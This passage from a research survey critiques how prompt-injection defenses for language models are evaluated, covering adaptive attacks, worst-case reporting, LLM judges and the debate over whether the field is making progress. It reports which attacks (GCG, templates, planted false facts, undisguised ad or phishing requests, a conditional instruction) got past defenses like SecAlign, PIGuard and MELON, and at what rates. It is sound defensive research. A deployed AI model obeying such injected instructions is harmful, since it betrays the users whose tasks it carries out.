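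The 45% average utility that Geng and colleagues report for SecAlign++ under the adaptive attack is doubtful. SecAlign++ scored between 67% and 91% on the seven sets of short documents. On all six sets of long documents, the table lists exactly zero utility for every defense that lets the model answer, even where the attack succeeded in only 2% of cases. An attack that nearly always fails should not eliminate every correct answer, so the zeros probably come from a measurement that failed or was never made. Without them, the average is 83%.

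### Six rules

The table compares practice in 2024 and 2025 with five papers from 2026, the three above and two others. Of those two, *SecPO* trained on injections found by search, and *MINE* filters documents by relevance.

| Rule | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat model | Often. StruQ, SecAlign and DataSentinel did. | ReasAlign, LocalAlign and PIArena each give it a section. |
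| Attack adaptively | Seldom, and usually with a weak attack. | SecPO, MINE and PIArena did. LocalAlign adapted to markers it shares with older defenses. ReasAlign did not. |
| Use several attacks and take the worst | In part. SecAlign reported the highest of three rates, and Gemini's developers averaged three. | LocalAlign reports the highest of five template rates. SecPO and PIArena list attacks separately. |
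| Spend enough compute | Seldom. DataSentinel's adaptive optimization ran for 50 steps. | SecPO allowed up to 800 tries per case. PIArena used a small attacker. LocalAlign's plain GCG was weaker than templates. |
| Release code or weights | Often. Outsiders could download Meta SecAlign, PIGuard and PromptGuard, but Model Armor is closed. | ReasAlign and PIArena link to code, and SecPO's weights are public. |
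| Report the cost to normal use | Often. CaMeL's developers reported lost tasks and extra tokens. | All five did. |

Adaptive attacks are more common in this small sample than they were before the re-test. Few papers report the worst attack for each case, although doing so needs no extra runs. LocalAlign's results on InjecAgent show why this matters. Ordinary templates succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 13.5% of cases, and versions adapted to Meta SecAlign's markers succeeded in only 6.4%. An attacker who tried both on each case would succeed in at least 13.5% of cases, and possibly almost 20%.

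Developers now routinely report how much a defense degrades normal use, but they can choose a flattering comparison. Gong and colleagues stress that LocalAlign never scores more than about two percentage points below Meta SecAlign. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, LocalAlign scored 49.4%, compared with 56.7% for the undefended Qwen3 model.

Open code saves evaluators a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the 2018 image defenses, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. Nasr and colleagues now also want developers to give people an easy way to type text into the defended system, because people find attacks that programs miss.

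### No agreed limit on the attacker

In tests on images, the budget $e$ makes the robustness claim precise, keeps the correct answer fixed, and provides a scale for measuring partial robustness.

A defense's claim can be precise without limiting how much the attacker changes the input. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that requiring small changes is wrong for malware detection, where the altered program only has to keep doing its harm. Developers of prompt injection defenses can likewise state which emails or pages the attacker controls and which actions count as harm.

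Keeping the correct answer fixed is harder in text, because an attacker can change what the right answer appears to be by planting false facts instead of instructions. Geng and colleagues tested this on questions that a model answers from documents. The model gave the attacker's wrong answer in 81% of cases without a defense and in 44% to 82% with seven of the eight defenses. The eighth, Attention Tracker, reduced the rate to 1%, but with it the model answered no questions correctly on the same dataset even without an attack.

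An evaluator has to decide whether a defense is broken when the model relies on a false document. StruQ and SecAlign claim to keep a model from following planted commands, and in this case the model has not followed any. Neither defense is broken under the 2019 rule that attacks must stay within the stated threat model, even though the user gets a wrong answer.

Prompt injection research suffers most from losing a common scale for attack strength. An image defense with 74% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 is measurably better than one with 46%, and these results are comparable across laboratories. For text, researchers can vary the number of attempts or the money spent, but the results depend on the attacker and the task.

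In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the lack of a bound on the attacker's changes as one of several reasons why attacks on language models are harder to study than attacks on images. They suggest that a text problem could be bounded, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. Researchers have mostly chosen not to work on such problems.

### Judging whether an attack worked

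Many tests use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges make mistakes people would not, and that attackers can fool them like any other model. They also note that a defense that works much like the judge can get a near-perfect score, because it blocks exactly what the judge would have noticed. The output filter that blocked verbatim leaks had this advantage.

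The criticism applies most strongly to jailbreaks, because "harmful" text has no formal definition. The critics acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear. For example, AgentDojo uses ordinary code to check whether money was transferred.

Judging whether an attack succeeded becomes difficult again when the harm is in the answer itself. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions by hand and found 98 correct. Their judge also reported successful attacks in about 1% of cases that contained no attack, because some ordinary answers resembled what the attacker wanted. With errors of that size, a defense that scores 1% and another that scores 2% may be equally good. Many reports rank defenses by such differences, and they need a judge with a much lower error rate.

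Rando and colleagues also point out that companies update their models without announcing it. A researcher who downloads an image classifier can attack the same weights years later, but a prompt injection result on a commercial model may apply to a system that no longer exists.

### "Not making any progress"

Rando and colleagues first released their paper in February 2025, and a version titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* appeared at ICML in 2026. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they list seven difficulties. Six apply to prompt injection. The exception is deciding where one piece of training data ends and another begins. They add that image researchers have not solved even the simple problem of small perturbations after a decade of work, so another decade on harder problems may also achieve little.

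The body of the paper is more moderate than its title. It grants that newer models may generally be harder to attack. It recommends that research aimed at understanding robustness focus on narrow, formal problems that allow measurement, but accepts vaguer problems in research aimed at practical security when the harm is clear and immediate. It also recommends that each paper state which aim it has.

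Rando and colleagues argue that anyone who cannot solve a small formal problem has little hope of solving a larger one. They are replying to the view that the field looks stuck because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Their argument is persuasive for defenses that try to make a model resist every malicious text, but much weaker for agents, because a program can block an unwanted payment even if the model is still easy to fool.

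The paper offers little hope for defenses with principled foundations, and lists four existing kinds of defense: training on known attacks, training on the model's internal states, detectors, and random changes to the input. None of these limits what an agent may do. Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, had helped build CaMeL, which does limit an agent's actions. CaMeL solves only some tasks, but it is progress on a problem that image researchers never had, because a classifier takes no actions.

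Even if newer models are harder to attack, as some argue, fewer failures on average do not mean security against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues illustrated the difference in 2019. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can look for the bad input directly. Geng and colleagues also found that newer models don't always do better. They planted an undisguised request, such as an advertisement or a phishing link, in documents that ten models used to answer questions. The request succeeded in 92% of cases against GPT-4o, from 2024. Among models from 2025, the rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% for GPT-5 and 83% for Gemini 3 Pro.

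Some companies rely on layers of safeguards to make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but object that outsiders can't properly test complicated and secret systems. The undisguised request succeeded in 70% of cases against GPT-5, even though it had several layers of protection. Nasr and colleagues also got past several detectors at once. Layers may still be worthwhile for a company that mainly faces careless attackers, provided somebody measures how often the whole system fails.

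The last opposing view is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images, because a model never needs to explain how to build a bomb, while a classifier must answer "guacamole" for some images and not for others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a request for bomb instructions into harmless-looking questions. Prompt injection defenses don't have this possible advantage, because the same payment can be what the user wants one day and theft the next.

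### Why researchers repeated the mistakes

Ignorance of the image research can't be the whole explanation. David Wagner co-wrote the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients and then worked on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign. StruQ's developers tested it better than most, but an adaptive attack still broke it. Chawin Sitawarin helped build StruQ and later helped break it. Carlini and Tramèr both worked on CaMeL and on the 2025 re-test. Their experience may have influenced CaMeL, which does not need to recognize attacks. Other developers may well have been new to the subject, as the Sabre team's misunderstanding of "adaptive" suggests.

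The best-supported explanation for why developers tested defenses with fixed texts or short searches is that good attacks on text were hard to run. Gong and colleagues estimated that training their model on attacks optimized with GCG would take about 31,900 GPU-hours, over 6,000 times as much as their ordinary training. Nasr and colleagues also attribute the weak testing to the computation required and the lack of effective automated attacks.

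But cost is becoming a weaker explanation. By having Gemini models write the attacks, SecPO's developers trained a model of the same size in about 290 GPU-hours, plus the cost of the calls to Gemini, and testing a defense takes far less. Cost also can't explain why developers missed attacks that take only a few ordinary sentences, such as the conditional instruction that defeated *MELON*.

Nasr and colleagues offer a related explanation. In most of computer security, skilled people find the attacks, and programs help them. Image research was unusual because a few lines of code did better than any person. When researchers turned to language models, many treated the new problem like the old one and looked for another PGD. The record fits this explanation well. The StruQ, SecAlign, DataSentinel and LocalAlign papers all followed the rule of running the standard attack, with GCG as their main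 strong attack. But GCG was a poor attack, and handwritten texts often did as well or better on undefended models.

There is also good evidence that convenient benchmarks can make defenses look much stronger than they are. A developer can run a fixed set of attacks in a day and compare the result with earlier papers. On two older benchmarks, Geng and colleagues measured 0% attack success against both PIGuard and PromptGuard. On their own data, a template attack succeeded 22% of the time against PIGuard and 25% against PromptGuard, and an adaptive attack succeeded 79% and 92% of the time. Both the choice of data and the lack of adaptive attacks had therefore made the detectors look better. Geng and colleagues have an interest in replacing the older benchmarks, but their own group's defense, PISanitizer, did as badly in the same test. These results can't show that developers chose fixed benchmarks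 for their convenience.

There is less evidence that publication incentives explain why developers skipped rules. An adaptive attack can only make a new defense look worse, so its developers have a reason to stop testing early. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, which left most claims unchallenged. Reviewers at a leading security conference accepted Sabre although its results included an impossible accuracy. But the developers of StruQ and MINE published unfavourable results about their own work. Developers most often skipped the rules on using adaptive attacks and enough computing, which are the most likely to spoil a good result. Those rules also take the most work, so the effort involved would explain the pattern equally well. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to compare how reviewers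 treat defenses with weak tests and defenses whose developers report that a strong attack partly succeeded.
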